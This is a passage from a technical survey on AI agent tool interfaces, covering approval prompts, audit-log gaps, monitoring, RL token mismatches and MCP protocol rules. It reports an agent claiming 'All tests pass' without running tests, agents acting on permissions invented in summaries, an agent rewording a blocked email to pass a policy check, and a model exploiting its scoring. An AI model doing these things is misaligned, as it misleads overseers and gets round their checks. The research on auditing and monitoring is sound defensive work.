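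Stopped work is a larger drawback. If the registry of tool versions is unavailable, formation-consistent dispatch stops every call. Wang ran six live sessions in which the token blocked a call from the wrong agent or session, and none of the six finished its task. The setup may partly explain this, since in some sessions the model had another permitted way to proceed and didn't take it. Wang didn't test whether the token would let a legitimate handoff through.

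Incomplete records cause further stoppages. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that can block an action when it finds a violation or lacks enough evidence to decide. One agent finished 87% of its harmless tasks without the monitor, 83% with the monitor and complete records, and 77% with the monitor after the researchers removed some of the records.

Repeated prompts use up a person's attention. *SchemaCaps* compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published over 21 months. It counted how often each rule would ask the user to approve an existing tool again:

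| Ask again when | Repeat approvals |
|---|---|
| anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 |
| the schema changes | 1,197 |
| the schema may allow the agent to do more (the rule in *SchemaCaps*) | 645 |
| an old call would no longer be valid | 617 |

The strictest rule would trigger 807 prompts for changes to a title or description alone. The most lenient rule triggers the fewest prompts but accepts 412 updates that widen what a call can contain, without prompting for approval. *SchemaCaps* catches those 412 with only 28 more prompts than the most lenient rule. However, it ignores changes to descriptions and can't detect new behaviour behind an unchanged schema, so it would miss a change like the one in DBHub.

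The rule produces 645 prompts, slightly more than one per update on average, and all four rules would also produce prompts for the 907 tools that the updates added. Many of the 645 may concern harmless additions. *SchemaCaps* didn't measure how many of them a user would consider necessary, and it warns that this many prompts could still lead people to approve without reading.

Products can show fewer approval prompts by asking about larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan reviews in Devin, a coding agent, where a person can approve a plan and attach comments. A single review replaces many interruptions, but a plan is less detailed than the calls that follow. For example, a person who approves "create a repository for the project" has not said whether the repository should be private.

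## Audits of logs: what the record shows and what it misses

Suppose the company discovers that the repository is public and wants to know why. The plan, the model's call, the approval or the server could be at fault. An investigator will consult the audit log, which people or monitors use to check what an agent did and who allowed it. How much the investigator can determine from the log depends on which program along the execution path wrote each entry.

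### Four places to write an entry

A product can log an action at the model's output, at the policy check, at the executor, or in the affected system, such as a file system or a payment service. Take the deletion of `old notes.txt` again, in which a wrapper strips the quotation marks and `rm` deletes `notes.txt` instead. If all four places kept a log, the entries might look like this:

| Where | Entry | What the entry leaves out |
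|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 14:02:11, `call_1`, `rm -f "old notes.txt"` | whether the call ran, and in what form |
| Policy check | 14:02:11, `call_1`, `rm -f "old notes.txt"`, allowed by rule 7 | everything after the decision |
| Executor | 14:02:12, process 4127, `rm` with `-f`, `old` and `notes.txt`, exit code 0 | the model's call and the approval |
| File system | 14:02:12, process 4127 deleted `notes.txt` | the request, and the attempt to delete `old` |

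Each entry correctly describes what its own program handled, but no one could reconcile the entries without knowing about the wrapper. They are also hard to match up because the harness's identifier, `call_1`, doesn't reach the executor, so only the times connect the two halves of the table. An investigator with only the harness's entries would conclude that the agent deleted the right file. If they had only the file system's entry, they would learn that something running under the user's account deleted `notes.txt`, and might blame the user.

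A wrapper can also log a command as "executed" too early. If it logs the command on arrival, before stripping the quotation marks, its entry will match the harness's and seem to confirm it.

Most monitoring tools cover only one end of the path from an agent's request to its effect on the system. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLoupe* that LangSmith and Langfuse record prompts, responses and the tool calls that an agent framework reports, but miss effects outside the framework. Falco and Tracee record what the operating system does, but not the request behind it. *AgentSight* (2025) presents a tool that joins both kinds of record by following the processes an agent starts and matching times and arguments.

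Logs that link actions to an agent through the processes it started can miss work the agent schedules for later. Suppose an agent schedules a clean-up script for midnight. The computer's scheduler starts the script, perhaps long after the agent has exited, so the deletions don't trace back to any process the agent started. Bao and colleagues' tool, AgentLoupe, labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens or runs the file. It slowed three test tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. The evidence that it works comes from two case studies, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

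### Matching the log against what changed

With entries from both ends, a program can look for conflicts. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, compares *S*, the successful actions in the audit log, with *D*, the changes that actually occurred. Both are lists of operations and targets that keep duplicates. For the damaged deletion:

```
S = { (delete, old notes.txt) }
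D = { (delete, notes.txt) }
```

Metere's test compares the changes made with the log entries. A change with no entry counts as a bypass of the policy check, and an entry with no change counts as a forged record. When both occur, Metere classifies the mismatch as a wrong target. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses the same test.

The test ignores content, order and timing, so it would pass a command that wrote the wrong text to the right file. This can happen when Git Bash merges backslashes, the most common change in the Windows recordings. The test also can't detect a missing entry for a file the agent only read, because reading changes nothing. Its labels can also be misleading. If a network delivers one payment request twice, *D* contains two payments and *S* contains one, so the test reports a bypass even though the request went through the policy check.

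In Metere's experiment, the open-source assistant OpenClaw detected none of these mismatches, and Metere's modified version detected all of them. OpenClaw has no program that makes the comparison, so it could not have detected any. Metere also develops a proprietary version of the modified software.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures of how much a log preserves. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the log. Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of the necessary details that survive for each recorded action:

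```
ACR = recorded relevant actions / all relevant actions
RF  = average of (necessary fields recorded / necessary fields),
      taken over the recorded actions only
```

Relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, approvals and handoffs to other agents. The necessary fields are those needed to reconstruct an action's external effect. Here is an invented log of ten actions, each assumed to need four fields: the tool, its arguments, its result and the account it ran under.

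| Actions | Number | Fields recorded for each |
|---|---|---|
| File edits | 4 | all four |
| Shell commands | 2 | three, without the result |
| Emails | 2 | one, the tool's name |
| Actions by a script that the agent started | 2 | none |

```
ACR = 8 / 10 = 0.80
RF  = (4 × 4/4 + 2 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4) / 8 = 6/8 = 0.75
```

Only four of the ten actions have a complete entry, which can't be inferred from coverage or fidelity alone. A log with only the tool's name for all ten actions would have perfect coverage but a fidelity of 0.25, while one with only the four complete entries would have perfect fidelity but a coverage of 0.40.

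To compute coverage, an auditor needs another source that lists what really happened, because the ten in the first calculation can't come from the log alone. Fidelity measures whether a field is present, not whether it is accurate. If a log stores in its arguments field the deletion command as it was written, the entry gets full credit for that field even though `rm` received different arguments.

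Missing fields can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email, but its log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues call the rule undecidable in that case, because the log shows neither compliance nor a violation. More entries of the same kind wouldn't make the rule checkable.

Nian and colleagues don't report either measure for a deployed product. Their evidence on existing systems is indirect. They compared 11 earlier tools and proposals against five requirements:

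- The log allows someone to reconstruct each action.
- It covers every phase of the work, including retries and approvals.
- It contains enough to check the rules.
- It traces responsibility back to whoever started the task.
- It has protection against tampering.

None of the 11 fully met all five requirements. Many are research proposals that Nian and colleagues judged from the published papers, so the comparison is better evidence about research than about products in use.

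They also cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, and argue that systems with such faults are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is weak evidence about logs because the scanner looks for flaws in code, not missing log entries, and many of its findings may be wrong. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

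There is more direct evidence that better logging adds little delay. Aegis, a program from the same research group, intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the call's full arguments, output, time and policy decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. Aegis also signs its entries so that later tampering can be detected. But a signature doesn't show that an entry was accurate when it was written, and a wrapper between Aegis and the tool could still change the call.

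### Summaries, refusals and missing permissions

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that when a harness replaces a long session's history with a summary, the agent has no other record of what was replaced, and the next summary is built from that one. An omission can therefore last for the rest of the session. In tests on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that the first summary dropped about one of the task's three rules against cheating. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary omitted a restriction from the user, and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval.

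Summaries can also add permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open-weight models tasks with a separate ledger of what they were allowed to do. In one session, a manager named Ben Mehta approved a change of name and then withdrew the approval. The summary said that Mehta had approved the change on one condition. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it made the change in two of the four runs. After Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the agent never made the change.

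False permissions appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. Both rates are probably too low, because Chu's readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Removing the false sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but only from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu chose the pooled comparison after seeing the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An investigator who had only the summary and the later calls would think the change was authorised. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone, so the log has to keep the original history.

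A summary can also misreport a refusal as a rule. In another of Chu's sessions, the agent asked to publish to the wrong target and the system rejected the request. The summary recorded that publishing probably needed approval, although it didn't, and the restarted agent asked for approval in all four runs.

When a harness logs refusals as ordinary tool errors, a forbidden payment looks the same as a lost connection. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's first email, and the agent changed the text, tried again and received a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was never blocked or found a way around the check.

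Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Cowork, its agent for general computer work, describes separate events for permission decisions and tool results. This helps distinguish refused actions from failed ones, but a classifier check that fails partway through can still appear as "block". An analyst who counts every block as an attempted violation will therefore include some technical faults. Event sequence numbers also restart when a paused session resumes, so sorting by number alone could place an action before its approval.

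A log entry may also lack a link to the permission behind the action. "Allowed by rule 7" is useful only if someone kept the text of rule 7 as it stood that day. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an entry that links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan, the credential that granted permission and the policy version. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that a trace can record a call without the policy version. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly described traces, but only six clearly described where someone could stop an action. These figures reflect what developers and researchers publish, so they may miss undocumented controls.

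### Products whose logs omitted real actions

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's files, sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the audit log. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed this by chance in July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. A user could also cause the omission deliberately.

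Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault as missing information within the audit events. If the events were logged without the file's details, an analyst who only counted entries would not have noticed the fault.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it in August 2025. It didn't issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't need to install anything. It also told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher had demonstrated the logging errors at a security conference a year earlier. Organisations that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have incomplete logs without knowing it.

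A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that administrative changes to an agent's authentication, conversation logging, sharing and publication left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed all four kinds of change as logged. People rather than agents made these changes, but the changes determine who can use an agent and whether its conversations are recorded.

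Microsoft fixed all four gaps by early October 2025. In November, Datadog found that two of the log entries had stopped appearing reliably, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software and benefits from attention to such gaps, but its test is simple to repeat. Its researchers made each change themselves, waited 24 hours and looked for the entry. Because they knew which changes they had made, they could tell when an entry was missing.

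Anthropic disclosed a larger gap in its own product. In March 2026, its help page said that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of Claude's use. Anthropic told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed audit trails. It has since added Cowork and some Claude Code sessions to the API for Enterprise customers. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists what the test version still leaves out, including Claude Code on the web and sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

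### Wrong blame and wrong counts

When a log stops at the model's output, the model tends to look responsible for faults that occur later. A transcript judge working from such logs blamed the model for 97 of 102 failures. Asking the agent what happened does not solve the problem, because agents sometimes report work they never did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "All tests pass" in a session whose log shows no test run. A company that wrongly blames the model might retrain it or forbid a command while a faulty wrapper keeps damaging calls.

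Violation counts are just as sensitive to gaps. Suppose the company with the invented ten-action log requires approval for every email, but the log's two email entries contain only the tool's name. A monitor that treats missing evidence of approval as compliance will report no violations, and one that treats it as a breach will report two. The true number could be from zero to four, because the two unrecorded actions might also have been emails. A more accurate report would give no confirmed violations, two undecidable cases and an unknown number of missing entries.

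Counting refusals is a poor way to detect violations. In Wang's experiment with the commit hook, a monitor that counted refusals would have flagged ten harmless attempts and none of the nine commits that included the scratch file.

### Fuller records and their privacy cost

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle if the harness kept exactly what it sent to the model. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built a research tool called TRACE that does this. It saves the following for each run:

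- the system prompt and the full context before each model call
- the exact request sent to the company that runs the model
- every tool definition and tool call
- the user memories given to the model, and any changes to them
- changes to files in the agent's workspace

A record of the model's outputs, the requests sent to it, and its tool definitions would help investigate the reports of Claude acting on consent that it wrote itself. The model produced the invented "yes" if it first appears in the model's output, whereas the harness inserted it if it first appears in a request under the user's label. The saved tool definitions would also show which default they described to the model before it asked for a repository.

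But the request shows only what left the harness. vLLM damaged some Kimi K2 prompts after the requests arrived, so a copy from the harness would have looked normal. TRACE doesn't record what each later hop received either. For the damaged deletion, an investigator would see the correct command and, if `notes.txt` was in the workspace, the loss of that file, but would still have to work out which program changed the command.

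The main objection to keeping complete logs is that prompts, files and tool results contain private information, often about people who never used the agent. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete records can conflict with the European data protection principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. Shi and DiFranzo add that different readers need different parts of the record. A developer may need the full sequence of calls, while a person whose booking an agent changed may only need to know what the agent did, under what authority, and how to have it corrected.

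Cowork's monitoring is an awkward compromise between privacy and detail. By default, current versions export only metadata, which omits the arguments of tool calls and the text of error messages, and with them much of what an investigator would need to recognise a changed call. The metadata still includes the paths of connected folders and, in many setups, the user's email address.

Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, restricted access, encryption and hashes (short fingerprints computed from data), but don't establish which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. Hashes could show that the executor received something different from what the model wrote, without storing either text. The software would have to compute them from the parsed action, because harmless differences in quoting would otherwise trigger false alarms. Even then, anyone who could guess a short command could confirm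 the guess by computing its hash, unless the software used a secret key.

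## Training runs: how interface faults enter the data

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the exact tokens a model produced, so a training run needs a record of those tokens, whereas an audit log can store a tool call in any wording that preserves its meaning. Most harnesses store messages instead of the original tokens. They turn the messages back into tokens for every new request and sometimes get a different sequence.

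### Credit goes to tokens

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt. The trainer raises the probability of the tokens in good attempts and lowers the probability of those in bad ones. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives an example. A user asks for 2+2, the model writes a call to a calculator, the harness adds the result, and the model writes the answer. The trainer adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the call and the answer, because the model didn't write the question or the tool's result.

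To find out whether the model has called a tool, the harness decodes its tokens into text, parses the text and stores a message. For the next turn, a chat template turns all the stored messages back into one long text, and a tokenizer cuts that text into tokens. This round trip can change the sequence in several ways:

| Change | What the model wrote | What the next prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
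| Different tokens, same text | `Hel`, `lo` | `Hello` |
| Different spacing | `{"cmd":"ls"}` | `{"cmd": "ls"}` |
| Missing text | reasoning and a tool call | the tool call alone |

LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post by the developers of the training framework Miles, describes all three. A tokenizer always splits a given text into the same tokens, but a model can generate that text as a different sequence of tokens. If it generates `Hel` and then `lo`, the decoded text is "Hello", which the tokenizer encodes as one token instead of those two. The extra space appears because a program parsed the tool call into a structure and then converted it back to text with its own formatting.

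Text goes missing when a template treats a message differently depending on what follows it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, write the problem as

```
Template(A + B) ≠ Template(A) + Template(B)
```

Adding a message to a conversation should leave the earlier tokens unchanged, but Qwen3's chat template breaks this rule. When a conversation ends in a tool call without any reasoning, the template puts an empty reasoning block before the call, but it omits that block once a tool result follows. Hugging Face tested 19 templates by adding a tool result, and Qwen3's was the only one that altered the earlier text. Changing one line of the template fixed the problem.

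That test covers only tool results. Terminus-2, the harness that types commands into a terminal, sends the terminal's output back as a user message. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any reasoning that comes before the last user message, so they remove the reasoning behind each command once its output arrives.

### What happens to the probability ratio

Many training methods reuse a rollout after the model has begun to change. They compare the updated model with the one that generated the rollout, token by token:

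```
ratio = P_new(token | earlier tokens) / P_old(token | earlier tokens)
```

Suppose the model sampled a token with a probability of 0.50 and an update raises this to 0.55, so the ratio of new to old probability is 1.10. Now suppose the template removed some reasoning from the trainer's copy of the earlier tokens, and without it the updated model gives the token a probability of only 0.44. If the trainer divides this by the recorded 0.50, the ratio is 0.88, so the token seems to have become less likely even though the update made it more likely.

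Some trainers recompute the old probability as well, as *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does in training a model for long tasks in a Linux terminal. If the old model would have given the token a probability of 0.40 without the reasoning, the ratio is 0.44/0.40, or 1.10 again. This ratio looks normal, but it is calculated for a context that never occurred in the rollout, so it can hide the mismatch.

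### How training teams keep the tokens

Hugging Face recommends never re-encoding text that came from decoding. The training program adds the model's tokens to a running buffer as the model produces them. It still parses the text to find tool calls, but it never turns the parsed message back into tokens. To add a tool result, it renders a dummy conversation with and without the result and appends the difference to the buffer.

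Miles keeps such a buffer in a server between the agent and the model. The details vary by model. Qwen3 stops just before a line break that its template expects, so Miles adds it. GLM-4.7 ends a reply with a marker for whoever speaks next. If the marker names the wrong speaker, Miles replaces it and excludes it from training. After each rollout, Miles renders the whole conversation from scratch and compares the result with the buffer. It tolerates differences in the model's own text, such as unusual spacing, and treats any other difference as a bug. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that an undetected mismatch can corrupt training "without producing any error".

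Training is also more efficient when every turn extends the previous one exactly, because the trainer can process a task of 30 to 50 turns as one sequence instead of reprocessing the history for each turn. LMSYS estimates that this reduces computation by an order of magnitude.

The buffer works best when the model receives its contents as the next prompt. With an existing harness, the model has often already replied to a re-rendered prompt. Some frameworks restore the original tokens before training. He and colleagues object that the reply then follows a context the model never received. Agent Lightning, their framework, joins two calls only if the second prompt contains the first prompt and reply token for token. Otherwise it starts a new training sample. In their coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.4 samples. Sub-agents and summaries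 can also split a rollout, so these figures don't measure tokenization faults alone.

NVIDIA's Polar records the tokens at a proxy, a program that passes requests between the harness and the model. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that the model sampled every token under training. Polar is among the frameworks that He and colleagues list as not putting original tokens back, but by its own description, its merging method does insert the originally sampled reply, after checking only that the new prompt begins with the old one. If the harness had re-rendered that reply differently, then in training the next reply would follow a different context from the one it was sampled in, which the guarantee doesn't rule out.

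Summaries cause a larger break because they replace much of the history at once. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what comes after it, but acknowledges that this can leave a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands. The approach in Agent Lightning discards less data because the replies before a summary can form their own samples. Each reply is still valid as long as the trainer pairs it with the prompt the model received.

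T1 is a 122-billion-parameter model that may make more than 300 tool calls on one task. Yang, Shi and colleagues kept the sampled tokens for training and also addressed a second source of mismatch. Each layer of T1 sends a token through 8 of 256 small networks, and tiny numerical differences can make the trainer select different networks from those used in the rollout. The trainer therefore replays the recorded choices. Together, the two measures reduced the log-probability gap between rollout and training from 0.021 to 0.013, or from a difference in probability of about 2.1% to 1.3%. The tokens under training all matched those in the rollout. The combined figure doesn't show how much the matching tokens contributed.

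Even when the text matches exactly between rollout and trainer, it can still differ from what the model sees in production. Miles, for example, changes templates to keep old reasoning during training. If a company then serves the model with the original template, the model will work from histories it rarely saw in training. A developer can check for this mismatch before training by rendering sample conversations with the production template and comparing them with the training text. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models for programming agents, reports that formatting was one of the choices critical to stable training.

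### How far a changed token moves the update

Hugging Face describes the training signal after a token mismatch as "completely unreliable". Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested how much difference such a mismatch makes when the text and its score stay the same. They split selected tokens in two, as if the model had written `T` and `he` instead of `The`.

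From one starting point, they computed an update on a batch of eight rollouts with the original tokens, and another on the same batch with some tokens split. They also computed an update on a different batch, as a yardstick:

```
R = distance(original batch, same batch with split tokens)
    / distance(original batch, different batch)
```

They divided each distance by the average size of the two updates it compares. An *R* of 1 means that splitting the tokens moves the update as far as replacing all the rollouts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model learning three-digit addition, *R* was 0.556 when about one token in 25 was split and 0.945 when a third were. Splitting the earliest possible token in each rollout moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. *R* also rose with the share of split tokens in three larger models.

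These effects are large for an invisible change, but the baseline they are measured against is also large, because updates on different batches pointed in only loosely similar directions (a cosine of 0.308, where 1 would mean the same direction). The effects of splitting also pointed partly the same way from batch to batch, so they might accumulate over a training run instead of cancelling out. Dong and Qin measured this only at fixed points in training, so they can't say whether the direction persists.

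One might hope to correct the update by giving tokens different weights. Dong and Qin prove that this can't work in general, using a toy model that writes two-letter strings. Suppose it samples `ab`, and λ is the strength of the update:

```
change in log(P(ba) / P(bb)) = λ × (P(bb) − P(ba))    one token per string
change in log(P(ba) / P(bb)) = 0                      one token per letter
```

With one token per string, raising the probability of `ab` lowers the likelier alternatives more, which shifts the balance between `ba` and `bb`. That balance stays the same with one token per letter, because the update doesn't affect the choice of letter after `b`. Unless `ba` and `bb` are equally likely, the two versions agree only when λ is zero and nothing changes. The proof assumes a separate table of probabilities for each tokenization, but a real network shares its parameters between them.

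Such mismatches are rare in practice. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded rollouts from four models, up to 5.2% of rollouts changed, but no setting had more than 0.08% of its tokens change. In their experiments, they split at least 3% of tokens, more than 35 times the highest natural rate. Most of the natural changes also merged tokens rather than splitting them.

A training test with 18 pairs of runs on school mathematics gave a weak result. In each pair, one run trained on the sampled tokens and the other on a version with a tenth of them split. The run with the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The preregistered plan excluded two pairs, which raised the average to 2.9 points (interval 1.0 to 4.6). Dong and Qin prefer the figure for all 18 because the exclusion rule favours the sampled tokens.

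Hugging Face's warning therefore looks too strong for changes that preserve the text. But the 0.08% figure excludes missing reasoning and rewritten tool calls, which also affect agents. Dong and Qin constructed nine examples of a rewritten tool call, and the text changed in all nine. A template that deletes whole passages of reasoning alters far more of the context than a split token does, and none of these studies separately measured the effect of such deletions on a training update.

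### Faults in the score

A token mismatch can also change how much credit an attempt receives. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Trainers often subtract the average score, so the success counts for +0.5 and the failure for −0.5. Suppose mismatches then split the successful attempt into three samples, each scoring 1. If the trainer averages over samples, the average becomes 0.75. Each piece of the success now counts for +0.25 and the failure for −0.75, although the model did nothing differently.

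He and colleagues argue for averaging over whole attempts. In their coding runs, the highest validation score was 35.0% when they averaged over samples and 33.1% when they averaged over attempts. It was 38.2% when they averaged over attempts and also gave each attempt equal weight in the update. Their argument is convincing, but differences this small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues saw a worse outcome in Polar when they treated every model call as its own sample and gave each one the whole session's score. The model learned to exploit the scoring, which they attribute to credit going to the wrong calls.

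A score can also depend on something the model never saw. Each task for T1 has written instructions and a hidden test program. If the program checks for a file format that the instructions don't mention, the trainer penalises a model that followed its instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues had a language model look for such mismatches and for tests that were too weak. One pass accepted 5,902 tasks, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. The researchers then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and checked again. Based on these counts, synthetic tasks seem to need this kind of check, but the counts depend on the auditing model's judgement.

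The opposite fault would pass too much text to the scoring program. LMSYS notes that models sometimes fail to close a reasoning block. If a parser relies on the closing marker to separate private reasoning from the answer, the program could end up scoring the reasoning too. Training would then reward the model for reasoning that scores well, and people who monitor the reasoning could rely on it less.

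### Invented fields in correct edits

A harness can also affect training by accepting mistakes. The clearest clue comes from Ronacher, who investigated the invented fields in Pi's edit tool in July 2026. A typical faulty call looked like this:

```
{"path": "some/file.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "...",
            "newText": "...",
            "requireUnique": true}]}
```

In the faulty calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last character, and only the added field broke Pi's schema. The field names varied widely and included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `newText2`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 made this mistake, while older Claude models didn't.

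A simple request to edit a file never triggered the fault. Another user's long session did trigger it, after the model had read files and worked out a problem before writing an edit of several lines. About 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed in that session, but none failed with strict tool calling.

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic trains newer models in Claude Code or something like it, and that this harness accepts malformed calls. Claude Code does repair many such calls. It accepts several names for the same argument, converts values of the wrong type, fixes broken character codes and drops unknown fields. If the edit then succeeded in training, the model would get full credit despite the malformed call.

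A training update can reinforce an interface fault when the attempt containing it succeeds. Suppose three attempts at a task score 1, 1 and 0, and one of the successes contains an invented field. Subtracting the average of two thirds gives each success a weight of +1/3, so a trainer that keeps the original sampled tokens reinforces the invented field along with everything else in that attempt. If the harness removed the field and the trainer re-encoded the cleaned message, the update would instead reinforce a correct call that the model hadn't written.

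But a strict harness wouldn't necessarily teach the model better. Pi rejects the faulty call and the model tries again. If the second call succeeds and the task passes, the attempt still scores 1, and the rejected call gets credit along with the rest of the sequence. The model would learn to avoid the mistake only if the wasted call lowered the score, for example because the model ran out of turns.

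Other explanations also fit the case:

- **A habit from another tool.** Claude Code's edit tool takes an old text, a new text and an optional field called `replace_all`. Ronacher suspects that the model has learned to expect an optional field, has no familiar name for it in Pi, and makes one up. This would explain the variety of names, and it could happen even if the training harness rejected every mistake.
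- **A difficult format.** Pi's edits sit inside a list, so the model probably has to write several hundred tokens of escaped text and then choose between closing the object and adding another field. This may explain where the mistake occurs, but not why older models avoided it.
- **The session history.** Removing the model's earlier reasoning halved the failure rate, so something in the history contributes. That could be true whatever caused the tendency in the first place.

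OpenAI has said that it trains its models on its own edit tool, `apply_patch` (Willison, 2026). Ronacher tested all the available Codex models except GPT-5.6 and found no similar decline, so training on one edit tool doesn't always produce invented fields. But this comparison helps only a little, because OpenAI's format can also signal when the software should enforce valid JSON, which might suppress such errors whatever the model has learned.

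Polar's results show how strongly a model's performance can depend on the harness. Xu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in four harnesses and tested each version in the harness it had trained in:

| Harness | Programming problems solved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
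| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The model was almost useless in Codex until it had been trained there, probably because the tools were unfamiliar. This fits the idea that training makes a model dependent on particular tools. It doesn't show that training in one harness makes a model worse in another, since Xu and colleagues didn't test the trained versions across harnesses.

Researchers could test Ronacher's hypothesis directly by training copies of one model in two versions of a harness, one that drops unknown fields and one that rejects them, and then comparing the copies in a third. Without such a test, the evidence is one user's session, the repairs in Claude Code's program and a plausible mechanism. Ronacher acknowledges that outsiders can't see how Anthropic trains its models.

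### Correct calls that lose credit

An execution path that damages correct commands could train a model not to write them. Suppose a model correctly quotes the filename in a command to delete `old notes.txt`, but a wrapper strips the quotation marks and the task fails. The trainer will lower the probability of the tokens in that command, including the quotation marks. Over many rollouts, the model might learn to avoid quotation marks or to add extra ones that survive the wrapper. This is an inference from how the update works, not an experimental result.

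In the experiments on command delivery, when the prompt described an added parser, GPT-5.6-sol wrote commands that worked with the parser, but many of them failed without it. A model that learned the same workaround in training would keep using it in harnesses that deliver commands correctly, and removing a line from the prompt would not fix the problem.

The size of the problem depends on the training environment. Many environments run on Linux, where calls changed in the replays mainly with harnesses that type or rewrite commands, such as Terminus-2.

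Matching the tokens can't reveal this fault, because the trainer has exactly the tokens the model sampled, and the call was changed afterwards. A training team would have to compare what the model wrote with what the executor received. The team could then exclude failed attempts that contain a changed call, or repair the path between the model and the executor and rerun those attempts.

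## Protocol designs and the tests behind them

Comparing the written call with the executed one reveals a fault only after it has happened. Protocol designers try to prevent the fault, and their proposals amount to six rules:

1. Parse a call once, and give the policy layer and the executor the same result.
2. Refuse a call that can't arrive as written.
3. Attach the tool's identity, version and schema hash to the call.
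4. Tie each result to its call.
5. Report "unknown" as an outcome of its own.
6. Make repeated calls safe.

The Model Context Protocol follows some of these rules in part and leaves the rest to the people who build harnesses and servers.

### What MCP guarantees today

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Most of its requirements for tool calls are in *Tools* (2026). In the table, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

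| Subject | What the revision specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas | Every tool has an input schema, and servers must validate all inputs. If a tool declares an output schema, its results must match it. | Whether to declare an output schema or forbid unknown fields |
| Errors | Protocol errors cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors. Tool execution errors cover problems such as a date out of range, and harnesses should show them to the model. | Whether the action took effect before the error |
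| Results | Every result must carry the type `complete` or `input_required`. | How to report an unknown outcome |
| Tool changes | The list of tools must not differ between connections with the same permissions. Servers that support change notices should send them to subscribers. | How to tie a call to the definition the model read |

The type `complete` means only that the exchange has ended. A failed call can also have this type, along with an error flag.

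Model Context Protocol (MCP) schemas can now use any keyword from the 2020 version of JSON Schema, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Claude's strict mode supports only part of JSON Schema, so a valid MCP schema can contain limits that constrained decoding doesn't enforce. The server then has to catch violations of those limits.

The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Kim and Kang found a fault in OpenClaw where a reconnection sent a call to the wrong session. Including the identifier in the call should help with this fault, but the model has to copy it correctly.

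### One reading, or none

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* that a policy check and an executor can parse the same message differently, and that having both use a single parse removed the problem in their tests. Sharing a parse is easiest inside one program. When the executor runs elsewhere, the program has to turn the parsed call back into text to send it, and another parser has to read it.

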